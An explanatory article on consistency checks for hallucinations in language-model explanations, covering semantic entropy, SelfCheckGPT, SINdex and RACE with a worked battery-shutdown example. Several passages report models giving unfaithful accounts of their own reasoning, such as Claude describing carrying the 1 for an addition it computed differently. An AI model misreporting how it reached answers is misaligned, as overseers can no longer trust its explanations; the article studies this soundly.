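# Consistency-based methods for detecting hallucination in explanations written by language models

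## What explanations get wrong and what consistency checks compare

People ask large language models to explain why a machine failed, why a patient's record points to one diagnosis, or why the model itself gave a particular answer. The explanations usually read well, but some contain hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that the available documents don't support. Consistency checks are automatic methods for finding these statements. A check has a model write several explanations of the same thing, measures how far they agree with one another or with the documents, and then flags the doubtful ones or selects the best.

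This invented example is small enough to check by eye. A battery has shut down, and an engineer gives a language model the following log and asks why.

> The fan stopped at 13:40. A cell passed 60 °C at 14:02. The controller opened the relay at 14:03. Voltage stayed within limits.

The relay is the switch between the battery and whatever it powers, so the shutdown happens when the relay opens. The log is the *source*, meaning the documents, facts or data an explanation should be based on. An *explanation* is the text a model writes to say why something is so, or why it gave an answer. A *claim* is one checkable statement from an explanation, such as "the fan stopped before the relay opened". Claims need to be judged separately because an explanation with five true claims and one false one can't be accurately described as simply true or false.

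Splitting a text into claims takes care. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, point out that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, so a tool that drops the hedge judges something the model never wrote. The word "because" also adds a causal claim. The log in the example records when events happened but not why, so the causal claim relies on ordinary knowledge of fans and relays. The example assumes that this claim is correct.

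### Truth, support and faithfulness

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. According to Liu and colleagues, translation researchers first used the word for output that was disconnected from the source text. Summarisation researchers used it for passages that the document did not support, even if they were true. As models became more capable, it came to mean fluent text that is false in much current work. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), covers both senses by defining hallucination as fluent content that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence".

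A statement can meet one half of that definition and fail the other. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a prompt contains the sentence that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is true, but it contradicts the source. Whether it counts as a hallucination depends on which reference the user had in mind, so Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to specify its reference, and which one takes priority when two conflict.

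Definitions also differ on whether an unverifiable addition counts as a hallucination. Alansari and Luqman describe a model that names the right author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be correct, but the reference text does not mention it. They call an unverifiable addition an extrinsic hallucination and a contradiction of the source an intrinsic one. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, an addition whose truth remains unknown is not a hallucination. Two teams could therefore report quite different hallucination rates for the same outputs.

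Unlike a summary, an explanation can also be judged on whether it describes how the model reached its answer. An explanation that does is *faithful*. Many papers also call a text "faithful" when its source backs it up, but "supported" is the clearer word for that. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that mentions the true causal factors behind the model's decision. It tests for this by inserting something into the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. The explanation should mention the insertion if and only if it changed the answer.

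An explanation can be true, supported or faithful without being either of the other two. Suppose the engineer adds the note "probably heat" to the prompt, and the model answers "overheating" entirely because of this note. The model explains that the fan's bearing had seized, and a technician later finds a seized bearing. The explanation is true, but it is unsupported because the log contains nothing about bearings, and unfaithful because the bearing played no part in the answer. Suppose instead that the model explains that a cell passed 60 °C, but the sensor was faulty and the cell stayed cool. The log supports this explanation, but it is false, and it is unfaithful because the answer still came from the note. Finally, suppose the note is "probably overvoltage", and the model answers that the voltage was too high and explains that it relied on the note. This explanation is faithful, but what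 it conveys about the battery is false and contradicts the log.

A model can give a correct explanation that doesn't describe its own reasoning. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced the computation inside the company's model Claude as it added 36 and 59. One path approximated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is correct but is not the method it used. A model can also get the answer wrong and faithfully describe the reasoning that led there, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable*. They distinguish both correctness and faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, and cite studies in which people found explanations persuasive even though the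 model's answer was wrong.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how faithful current explanations are by having other models predict how a model would answer a slightly altered question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. Over 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction, but 5–15% of them led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. Nothing in the wording of the first explanation was suspicious, and the inconsistency showed only when the model answered the altered question.

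Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that even tests of this sort are flawed, because language models react to trivial changes such as a missing comma, so a changed answer does not cleanly show what the original answer depended on. The term "self-consistency check" can also be misleading. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) uses it for a test in which a model edits a CV so that its own hiring verdict should flip, and the edited CV is then submitted in a fresh session to see whether the verdict does flip. This test compares an explanation with the model's behaviour rather than comparing several explanations with each other.

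An explanation can fit a model's answer without fitting the source text. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) had four models answer questions about short texts and explain their answers. They scored each explanation for factuality, meaning that the text supported it, and for consistency, which here means that it implied the model's answer, not that samples agreed with each other. On a synthetic test, when OpenAI's InstructGPT gave its answer before its explanation, 95.2% of the explanations were consistent but only 51.6% were factual. For the stronger text-davinci-002, the figures were 96.4% and 83.2%.

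The pattern did not always hold. When InstructGPT wrote the explanation before the answer, 72.8% of explanations fitted the text and 64.8% fitted the answer. In one failure, the question asked for the number of chapters in a manga artist's best-known series. The text gave 24 volumes for that series and 64 for a decoy, and the explanation attached the 64 to the wrong title. Inaccurate explanations did tend to accompany wrong answers. In the synthetic test with the answer first, an explanation's factuality matched the correctness of the answer in 89.6% of cases.

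### Sampling, embeddings and entailment models

A check gets several explanations from one model by *sampling*. At each step, the model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random in proportion to them. A setting called *temperature* divides the scores before the conversion. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with four candidate words to follow "So long and thanks for". At temperature 1, the most likely word, "all", has a probability of 0.44. This rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, while at 100 each of the four words has a probability of 0.25.

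Temperature 0 conventionally means always taking the most likely token, which should give the same text every time. But Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that identical inputs to the same model can still yield different outputs. Some models no longer offer the setting. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, says that temperature has no effect on Claude 5 Sonnet. Anyone checking that model has to rely on its default randomness and change the prompt to get more variety.

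To compare the resulting texts, one option is to turn each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a trained encoder produces to represent the text. Texts on similar matters tend to get lists that point in similar directions. *Cosine similarity* measures this as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) that gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have far more than two numbers. *aiXamine* (2025), on safety testing of language models, cautions that responses with similar embeddings can still contradict each other, so a high value does not guarantee that two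 responses state the same facts.

An *entailment model* is a classifier that takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. If the first text is the battery log, it contradicts "the voltage went over its limit" and leaves "the fan's bearing seized" open. The order of the texts matters, because "a cell passed 60 °C at 14:02" implies "a cell passed 60 °C", but the second doesn't imply the first. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this by treating two answers as having the same meaning only if each implies the other.

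### Explanation with explanation, explanation with source

With these tools, a check can compare explanations with one another or with their source. The methods differ in how they make each comparison and how they combine the two. Four explanations of the battery shutdown illustrate these differences.

| | Explanation | How it stands to the log |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The fan stopped, a cell passed 60 °C, and the controller opened the relay. | Right sequence, in the log's words |
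| E2 | The controller opened the relay, the fan stopped, and a cell passed 60 °C. | Nearly the same words, but the relay comes first |
| E3 | With no cooling, the battery overheated, and its control unit disconnected it. | Right sequence, in fresh words |
| E4 | The fan stopped, a cell passed 60 °C, the voltage went over its limit, and the controller opened the relay. | E1 plus an invented overvoltage |

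Comparing an explanation with its source tests whether the source supports it. This check should accept E1 and E3, reject the order of events in E2, and reject one claim in E4. A crude measure that counts shared words would instead accept E2, because it reuses the log's vocabulary, and reject E3, because it doesn't. Neither method can detect errors in the log itself, so if the temperature sensor was faulty, E1 passes even though it is false.

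Comparing explanations with each other requires no source document, which is useful because many questions come without one. Suppose one model wrote all four texts. The sequence of fan, heat and relay appears in E1, E3 and E4. The relay comes first only in E2, and the overvoltage appears only in E4. Treating those two claims as suspect assumes that facts a model has learned recur from sample to sample, while invented ones vary. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) sets out this assumption, and *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes the same intuition. For example, after "Lionel Messi is a", training has made "footballer" far more probable than "carpenter", so the samples will agree. After "John Smith is a", the probability may be spread over many professions, so the samples can differ. Manakul and colleagues generated a main answer at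 temperature 0, drew 20 more at temperature 1, and scored each sentence of the main answer by how well the samples supported it.

This is only a tendency. *SAC3* (2023) calls self-consistency "neither necessary nor sufficient" for establishing truth. A model may repeat a falsehood in every sample, and a high temperature may make the samples disagree even when the original answer was right. In the battery case, unlike the Messi case, the prompt contains the facts, so agreement probably depends as much on how reliably the model reads the log as on anything it learned in training.

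Whether a consistency check can catch an error therefore depends on the kind of error. An *unstable error* is a false statement that changes across samples or prompts. Farquhar and colleagues call such errors confabulations. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. A *persistent error* is a false statement that the model repeats across samples and prompts. Farquhar and colleagues list several possible causes, including common misconceptions in the training data and systematic failures of reasoning, and say that their method does not help with these errors.

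*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines self-consistent errors precisely enough to count them. An error qualifies if the model's temperature-0 answer and all 15 further samples mean the same thing and are wrong. The definition is strict, since one sample with a different meaning puts the error in the other category. But it is also lenient, because all the samples come from the same prompt and the error might disappear if someone reworded the question.

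If all four battery explanations included the invented overvoltage, comparing them with each other would give that claim the highest consistency score, even though it conflicts with the log. Without the log, the overvoltage would seem as well established as the stopped fan.

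## Sampling explanations and measuring how far they agree

How far explanations agree depends on the sampling method. Twenty samples from one prompt can match almost word for word, yet a small change to the prompt can produce a different explanation. Anyone building a consistency check therefore has to decide what to vary between samples before choosing how to score agreement.

### What to vary and what to hold fixed

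The easiest thing to vary is the *random seed*, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. The engineer with the battery log sends the same prompt ten times at a temperature above 0, and any difference between the explanations comes from chance. This exposes errors that arise when the model gives several continuations similar probabilities, such as a wrong part number where the correct one was rare in its training data. It is less likely to expose errors caused by the prompt, because every sample starts from the same prompt.

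Rewording the question can expose some of those. "Why did the battery shut down?" and "Why did the controller open the relay?" ask for the same explanation, so a claim that appears under only one of them is suspect. SAC3 compares answers to reworded questions in this way. The rewordings need to be equivalent. "What fault made the battery overheat?" assumes both a fault and overheating, so a different explanation would be a reasonable response to it.

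Shuffling the facts exposes errors that depend on a fact's position in the prompt. Three of the four entries in the battery log include a time, so the shuffled log still describes the same sequence of events. In a log without times, the order of the lines may be the only evidence of what happened first. Shuffling the lines would then change the information in the log, so the explanation should change too.

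Format covers the layout of the source and of the reply. Turning a table into sentences can reveal that the model read a value from the wrong column. In Ye and Durrett's experiments, asking InstructGPT for the explanation before the answer, instead of after, changed how often its explanations fitted the text. But a one-sentence explanation can include fewer claims than a page-long one, so mixing lengths lowers most agreement scores even if every claim is true. Unless the engineer is testing format, each prompt should request the same length and layout.

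The model version, the source and the temperature should stay fixed too. If the wording and the temperature change together, either could have caused a disagreement. Taking several samples for each wording helps separate the effect of wording from chance. For example, three wordings with four samples each give 12 explanations and 66 pairs, of which 18 share a wording and 48 do not. If the pairs that share a wording average 0.9 on an agreement score and the others average 0.6, the wording accounts for much of the disagreement. If both averages are 0.6, chance alone could explain the disagreement.

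### How much explanations change in practice

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, measured how explanations change with the prompting strategy. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records, such as two shops' listings for a camera, describe the same thing. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B did this for record pairs from ten datasets and explained each decision by scoring how much each field contributed. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and used three prompts: a plain task description, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and the plain prompt with ten solved examples.

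To compare two explanations, they ranked the fields by score and computed Kendall's tau. This measure counts the pairs of fields that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D):

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Two rankings of five fields that agree on eight of the ten pairs have a τ of 0.6, roughly ChatGPT-5's average. For Claude and Llama, τ often fell between 0 and 0.5, where 0 means no correlation. When the team repeated every experiment five times, the summary results varied by less than 5%, so the prompt probably mattered much more than chance. Those results are averages over many records, but single explanations may have varied more.

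The three prompts differed in more than wording. Solved examples show the model what a good explanation looks like, and for ChatGPT-5 and Llama they made the field scores significantly more faithful than the plain prompt did. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from one prompt producing better explanations than another, and a check that weighted all prompts equally would dilute the influence of the better ones. Teofili and colleagues did not shuffle the fields, so they did not measure sensitivity to field order.

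The rankings also varied with the level of detail. The researchers had the models score individual words, averaged those scores within each field, and compared the resulting ranking with the models' ranking of whole fields. The correlation was often close to zero. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models how they had worked out their scores. Claude described the same procedure in all 20 conversations, although its rankings varied with the prompt. If the check had compared only these descriptions, Claude would have looked very consistent.

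In *Exploring LLM-Driven Explanations for Quantum Algorithms*, d'Aloisio, Fortunato and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and the much smaller TinyLlama explain seven quantum programs, three times with each of two prompts. They compared the runs by the cosine similarity of their word counts, and the median for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 was between 0.7 and 0.8. Four software engineers rated each explanation from 1 (entirely wrong) to 5. When the prompt contained only the code, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.86 and Llama 2 averaged 2.02. Adding the algorithm's name and the number of qubits raised these ratings to 3.14 and 3.54, but the similarity between runs stayed in the same range, so the poor explanations were about as repeatable as the better ones.

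### How many samples to draw and what they cost

Drawing more samples helps detect false statements that a model fairly often leaves out, but does little to detect those it makes almost every time. If a model makes a false statement in a share r of its samples, and the samples are independent, the chance that all N samples contain it is r^N. When r is 0.8, that chance is 33% with five samples, 11% with ten and 1% with twenty. When r is 0.99, it is still 90% with ten samples.

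Experiments on short answers suggest sampling about ten answers per question. In *SINdex*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues (2025) tried between 2 and 14 samples per question with Llama 2 13B on four question-answering datasets. Detection improved up to ten samples and then levelled off. Farquhar and colleagues also chose ten. Long explanations contain more claims that can vary, so ten may not be the right number for them.

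Sampling several texts takes less time than generating them one after another, because a graphics processor can generate several at once. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, timed an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100 questions. One response took 30.9 seconds on average, and that response plus five samples took 43.3 seconds, or 40% more. A service that charges by the token would still bill for all six responses.

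Scoring can take more compute than sampling. N texts form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten samples and 435 for thirty. With embeddings, the encoder runs once per text and the comparisons are simple arithmetic. An entailment model must read the texts in pairs, and twice per pair if the check needs both directions. Abdaljalil and colleagues measured a 60-fold speed-up from embeddings at 200 samples. At ten samples, the choice between the two can be based on accuracy instead.

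### Scores for whole explanations

The simplest score is the mean cosine similarity between one explanation and all the others. If e₁ to e_N are the embeddings, the agreement of explanation i is

A(i) = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ cos(e_i, e_j), summed over every j other than i.

The four explanations of the battery shutdown show what raises this score. E1 and its paraphrase E3 are correct, E2 wrongly puts the relay first, and E4 reports an overvoltage that never happened. The cosines below are illustrative values chosen to reflect how closely the wordings match.

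| | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | – | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.887 |
| E2 | 0.96 | – | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.873 |
| E3 | 0.82 | 0.80 | – | 0.76 | 0.793 |
| E4 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 | – | 0.833 |

The correct paraphrase, E3, ranks last because the other three explanations share the log's vocabulary, which raises their agreement scores. Choosing the explanation with the highest agreement would select E1, which is fine, but discarding the outlier would remove E3 and keep both faulty explanations.

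*Semantic entropy*, the score that Farquhar and colleagues use, groups answers that imply each other and measures how widely the samples spread over the groups. If p(c) is the share of samples in group c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c).

The entropy is 0 bits if every sample falls into one group, and it grows as the samples spread across more groups. This version needs only the sampled texts. Another version weights the groups by the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers, and the two performed about equally well.

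For the battery, mutual entailment gives the groups {E1, E3}, {E2} and {E4}. E4 implies E1, but E1 does not imply the overvoltage, so they go in separate groups. The shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits, out of a possible 2. Unlike the mean cosine, this grouping puts the two correct explanations together. But it depends on a lenient reading, because "the battery overheated" does not strictly imply that a cell passed 60 °C. A strict entailment model would put E3 in its own group and raise the entropy to 2 bits. Farquhar and colleagues report that their method made this kind of error when it separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year, and so wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

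A 2024 study tested semantic entropy on five sets of trivia, general-knowledge, biomedical and arithmetic questions, with models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. It measured success by *AUROC*, the chance that a detector gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task. Entropy over exact wordings averaged 0.691, largely because it counts a change of phrasing as uncertainty. The bad cases included every wrong answer, even the persistent errors that semantic entropy cannot detect.

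These answers were about a sentence long. In a longer text, two samples can differ because they cover different things, and whole-text entailment fails as soon as one sample mentions an extra fact. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography written by GPT-4 into claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times. For each question, they calculated the entropy of those answers and the original claim, then averaged the results over the questions to score the claim. An engineer could treat an explanation the same way, but this would take several more model calls for every claim.

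SINdex, short for Semantic Inconsistency Index, forms the groups with embeddings instead of an entailment model. Abdaljalil and colleagues join each answer to its question, embed the combined text, and merge groups as long as the average cosine distance between them, 1 − cos, is at most 0.05. They then multiply each group's share by the average cosine within the group:

p′(c) = p(c) × mean cosine within c

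SINdex = −Σ p′(c) log p′(c)

One study clustered sampled answers by embedding instead of entailment because entailment can separate answers that agree. For example, one sampled answer was "The answer is Saturn" and another was "It is not Earth, it's Saturn". The second implies the first, but the first doesn't mention Earth, so the entailment model put them in separate clusters. Clustering by embedding put them together.

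On the battery explanations, it wrongly merges E1 and E2, which are 0.04 apart but disagree about what happened first. E3 and E4 remain alone. The adjusted share of {E1, E2} is 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48. The formula does not define a mean cosine for a single text, but if it counts as 1, the index is 1.51 bits. This nearly matches the semantic entropy of 1.5 bits, even though semantic entropy grouped the right explanations together and the index grouped a right one with a wrong one. A developer should therefore look at the groups as well as the score.

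The adjustment also has a flaw, because the adjusted shares no longer add up to 1. Abdaljalil and colleagues argue that looser groups always raise the index, but their argument requires a sum of 1. If ten samples form five pairs, for example, the index is 2.32 bits when similarity within each pair is perfect but falls to 2.28 when the cosine is 0.95, so the looser set looks slightly more consistent. The strict threshold keeps this effect small.

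In tests, SINdex beat semantic entropy by up to nine points. With Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, it scored 0.833 against 0.739. This result is weaker evidence because the tests used the same encoder to grade answers and to detect hallucinations. An answer counted as correct if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the embedding of the reference answer. If the encoder confuses two statements, the same error can affect both grading and detection.

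### Scores for single claims

A score for the whole text shows that something varies, but an engineer needs to know which claim to distrust. One way to find out is to list the claims in each explanation and compare the lists. The Jaccard index divides the number of claims that two explanations share by the number of different claims that they make between them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

E1 claims that the fan stopped, the battery overheated, the relay opened, and the relay opened last. E3 makes the same four claims, so J(E1, E3) is 1. E2 shares three of them but claims that the relay opened first, so J(E1, E2) is 3/5 = 0.6. E4 makes all four and adds the overvoltage, so J(E1, E4) is 4/5 = 0.8. Averaged over the other explanations, E1 and E3 both score 0.80, E4 scores 0.70, and E2 scores 0.57. This is the desired ranking, but it depends on which claims are extracted. If the extraction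 step had left out the claims about order, E2 would have scored as high as E1 and E3.

SelfCheckGPT, which checks a main text sentence by sentence, comes in several versions. In the one with an entailment model, the score of sentence r is the average probability that a sample contradicts it:

S(r) = (1 / N) Σ P(sample n contradicts r)

In the prompt version, a language model answers "yes" or "no" to whether each sample supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average across samples.

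The contradiction and support scores can differ when a model invents an extra detail. Suppose E4 is the main text and the other three explanations are the samples. No sample mentions the voltage, so none contradicts the invented overvoltage. E2 does contradict E4 about when the relay opened, but E4 is right about that. The contradiction score would therefore be about 1/3 because of E2's error, not because of the overvoltage. The support score works better here. It is 1 because no sample supports the whole sentence, though it doesn't show which part lacks support.

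Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, break the sentences down further. A language model turns the main text and every sample into facts of the form (head, relation, tail), such as (controller, opened, relay). A fact's score is the share of samples that lack it:

H(f) = 1 − (number of samples containing f) / N

With E4 as the main text, the overvoltage appears in none of the three samples, so it scores 1. The cell's temperature appears in E1 and E2 but only as "overheated" in E3, so it scores 1/3 under exact matching. To allow for paraphrase, a second variant uses a language model to check whether each sample's facts support the claim, and a third uses the model to check the claim against the sample's text instead.

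They tested these variants on biographies GPT-3 wrote and on FavaMultiSamples, a new set of knowledge questions from several fields. They reported the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR), which summarises what share of flagged items are really bad as the detector flags more items. Guessing scores about the share of bad items in the data, so the baseline differs between datasets. For sentences in the biographies, the best variant scored 0.925 and SelfCheckGPT's prompt version scored 0.936, compared with 0.730 for guessing. On FavaMultiSamples, the best variant scored 0.485 and SelfCheckGPT's prompt version scored 0.469, compared with 0.217 for guessing. Scoring a sentence by its worst fact worked better than averaging the scores of its facts.

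Splitting sentences into facts therefore helps only a little in detecting hallucinated sentences, but it helps more in finding which part of a sentence is hallucinated. On single facts from the biographies, the variant that uses the text of the samples scored 0.934, compared with 0.862 when SelfCheckGPT's sentence scores were applied to the facts. GPT-4o labeled the 5,488 facts by comparing them with Wikipedia.

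Sawczyn and colleagues then had GPT-4o correct the biographies. Without hints, 23% of the corrected sentences were factual. A list of suspect sentences raised this to 25%, and a list of suspect facts raised it to 31%, which the paper highlights as relative gains of 10.6% and 35.5%. Nearly two-thirds of the sentences were still wrong, because GPT-4o had to correct them from memory, without a reference text.

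*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) introduced ConFactCheck, which checks one text without drawing a set of full samples. Software marks the names, dates and numbers in the text. A small model writes a question for each, and the language model answers it at low temperature. GPT-4.1 mini judges whether the new answer matches the text. If it does, a statistical test compares the probability of the model's answer with those of the other likely tokens, and the method flags the fact if they were nearly equal. This test needs token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

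With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, ConFactCheck averaged 3.8 calls and 9.5 seconds. SelfCheckGPT's prompt version took 13.4 seconds with 20 samples, and an older version that generates quiz questions took 58.9 seconds. Across four datasets and two models, ConFactCheck's AUC-PR was higher than that of SelfCheckGPT's prompt version in three of eight comparisons, lower in four and equal in one. On biographies, ConFactCheck scored 0.86 and 0.85 with the two models, while SelfCheckGPT's prompt version scored 0.92 and 0.90.

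Focusing on names and numbers can miss errors in explanations. In E2, the software would probably mark only the temperature, which is correct. The error is in the order of events, which no question would cover. The questions would also miss most claims containing "because". When Gupta and colleagues replaced the marked items with random words from the text, the results barely changed, so how the items are chosen may matter less than it seems, at least for short factual answers.

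One of the failures reported for ConFactCheck would count as a success for someone checking explanations. The model was asked for the current name of the old State, War, and Navy Building in Washington. It correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it dated from 1952. ConFactCheck correctly flagged the year, since the building was constructed between 1871 and 1888. The benchmark counted this as a false alarm because the model had answered the question correctly.

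### When the answers agree and the reasons differ

Checks that compare only final answers can miss disagreement between explanations. Wang and colleagues give an example from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several facts. The question was where the multinational company founded by Robert Smith had its headquarters. Three of four responses from a small DeepSeek reasoning model ended with New York, but each explanation was about a different company: Smith Barney, a firm called Smith & Nance, and the advertising agency Ogilvy.

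Their method, RACE (Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation), scores both parts. It starts from an identity in information theory. For reasoning R, answer A and question Q,

H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R, A | Q).

The left side is the total uncertainty about the reasoning and the answer. It equals the sum of their separate uncertainties minus the information they share. RACE uses a stand-in for each of these quantities instead of computing it exactly.

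In RACE, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model first condenses each reasoning trace into the steps that lead to the answer. An entailment model then estimates the probability that each sampled chain of steps contradicts each step of the main chain. The reasoning score averages these probabilities over the samples and weights each step by the answer's attention to it. The answer score comes from SINdex. A third score measures the link between reasoning and answer as a language model's average uncertainty over the tokens of the sampled answers, given the main reasoning. For reasoning models, RACE adds a fourth score, the share of names and other entities in the full trace that are missing from the condensed steps, as a sign of speculation. RACE sums the scores with equal weights, and a higher total means a greater risk of hallucination.

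Wang and colleagues compared RACE with most of the scores above on four question-answering datasets, with five samples per question. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, labeled the answers by comparing them with references, so the labels did not come from embeddings. The AUROCs below are for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba.

| Score | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
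| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mean pairwise cosine | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| SINdex | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| RACE | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

RACE leads on three datasets and trails semantic entropy and SINdex on SQuAD. The plain mean cosine does surprisingly well, given how badly it ranked the battery explanations. This may be because short answers to factual questions often differ by a name or a date that makes up much of the text, while an explanation may contain one wrong clause among several right ones.

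Semantic entropy performs close to chance on Natural Questions here, although it averaged 0.790 in its original tests. On Qwen2.5-14B, a standard model that answered directly, it scored between 0.62 and 0.86 across the four datasets, and SINdex beat it by at most five points. Developers who change the model should therefore test the detector again.

Condensing the reasoning before comparing it improved detection considerably. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on HotpotQA, comparing the condensed steps gave an AUROC of 0.750 without any other score. Comparing the raw traces gave 0.612, probably because they contain many detours that differ between samples without affecting the answer. The full method reached 0.776.

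These figures measure how well RACE predicts a wrong final answer. A correct answer with invented reasons counts as a good case, so flagging it would lower a detector's score. The New York example suggests that comparing the reasoning can expose bad explanations, but the experiments do not measure how often it does.

An earlier method used explanations to judge answers in multiple-choice tests. Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, sample several explanations and have the model estimate how likely it is that the question implies each one. This estimate, ρ, becomes the explanation's weight. The model then reads the question together with each explanation and gives a probability for every answer. The confidence in answer a is the weighted average:

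p(a) = Σ ρ_n p(a | question, explanation n) / Σ ρ_n

Suppose three explanations of the battery shutdown have weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and give the answer "heat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10. The plain average is 0.65. The weighted average is 0.84, because the third explanation fits the question poorly and so counts for less. But the same model produces both the explanations and the weights, so it may give a mistaken explanation a high weight.

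With five explanations per question, this confidence score had an average AUROC of 0.859 for GPT-4 Turbo over five datasets, including medical and legal exams. Counting how often each answer appeared gave 0.801. For GPT-3.5 the averages were closer, 0.800 against 0.789, and on a set of physics questions the method did slightly worse than counting. Becker and Soatto suggest that short, simple questions benefit less from explanations. As with RACE, the labels apply to the answers rather than the explanations.

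### Testing the consistency hypothesis

All these scores assume that correct outputs resemble the other samples more than incorrect outputs do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned this assumption into statements that they could test. For each question they collected 30 outputs, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and marked each one as correct or incorrect. They then measured the similarity s(j, k) between every two outputs and sorted the values into two sets:

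S_C = all s(j, k) where output j is correct

S_I = all s(j, k) where output j is incorrect

Here k can be any other output, right or wrong. The hypothesis, called Sim-Any, is that the mean of S_C is greater than the mean of S_I. A variant called Sim-Correct compares each output only with the correct ones. Another, Sim-Separate, compares correct outputs with each other and incorrect outputs with each other. Only Sim-Any leads directly to a working detector, because nobody knows in advance which outputs are correct.

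In the battery example, whether the Sim-Any hypothesis holds depends on the similarity measure. It fails with the illustrative cosines, because the correct explanations E1 and E3 have an average agreement of 0.840 and the faulty E2 and E4 have 0.853. If agreement is measured by the overlap of claims, the averages are 0.80 for the correct explanations and 0.63 for the faulty ones, so the hypothesis holds.

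Xiao and colleagues used eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and the translation of questions into SQL database queries. Their main similarity measure was the Jaccard index. They split each dataset at random into groups of questions, pooled the similarities within each group, and used a one-sided t-test to check whether correct outputs had a higher mean similarity. They reported the share of groups in which the difference was significant (p < 0.05).

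Over whole datasets, the difference was positive for all three versions in all eight datasets, and it was largest for Sim-Correct. Smaller groups of questions passed the t-test less often. On Natural Questions, groups needed about five or more questions each before 60% of them passed. A detector needs a stronger result than this because it has to judge one question at a time. Part of the shortfall comes from having little data per question. But each output appears in many pairs, so the similarities are not independent and the t-test probably overstates the evidence.

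The labels for answers and summaries also call for some caution, because Xiao and colleagues counted an output as correct if it shared enough wording with a reference. An output may match both the reference and the other samples simply because its wording is ordinary. The hypothesis also held for SQL, where this problem doesn't arise because a query counted as correct if it returned the right data.

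They then used each output's average similarity to the others as a confidence score. This score had an AUROC of 0.82 on the conversational questions of CoQA, 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.74 on Spider, a set of SQL tasks. The average probability that the model gave its own tokens had AUROCs of 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62. Replacing the ordinary mean of the similarities with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values, raised the AUROC to 0.85 on CoQA and 0.76 on Spider.

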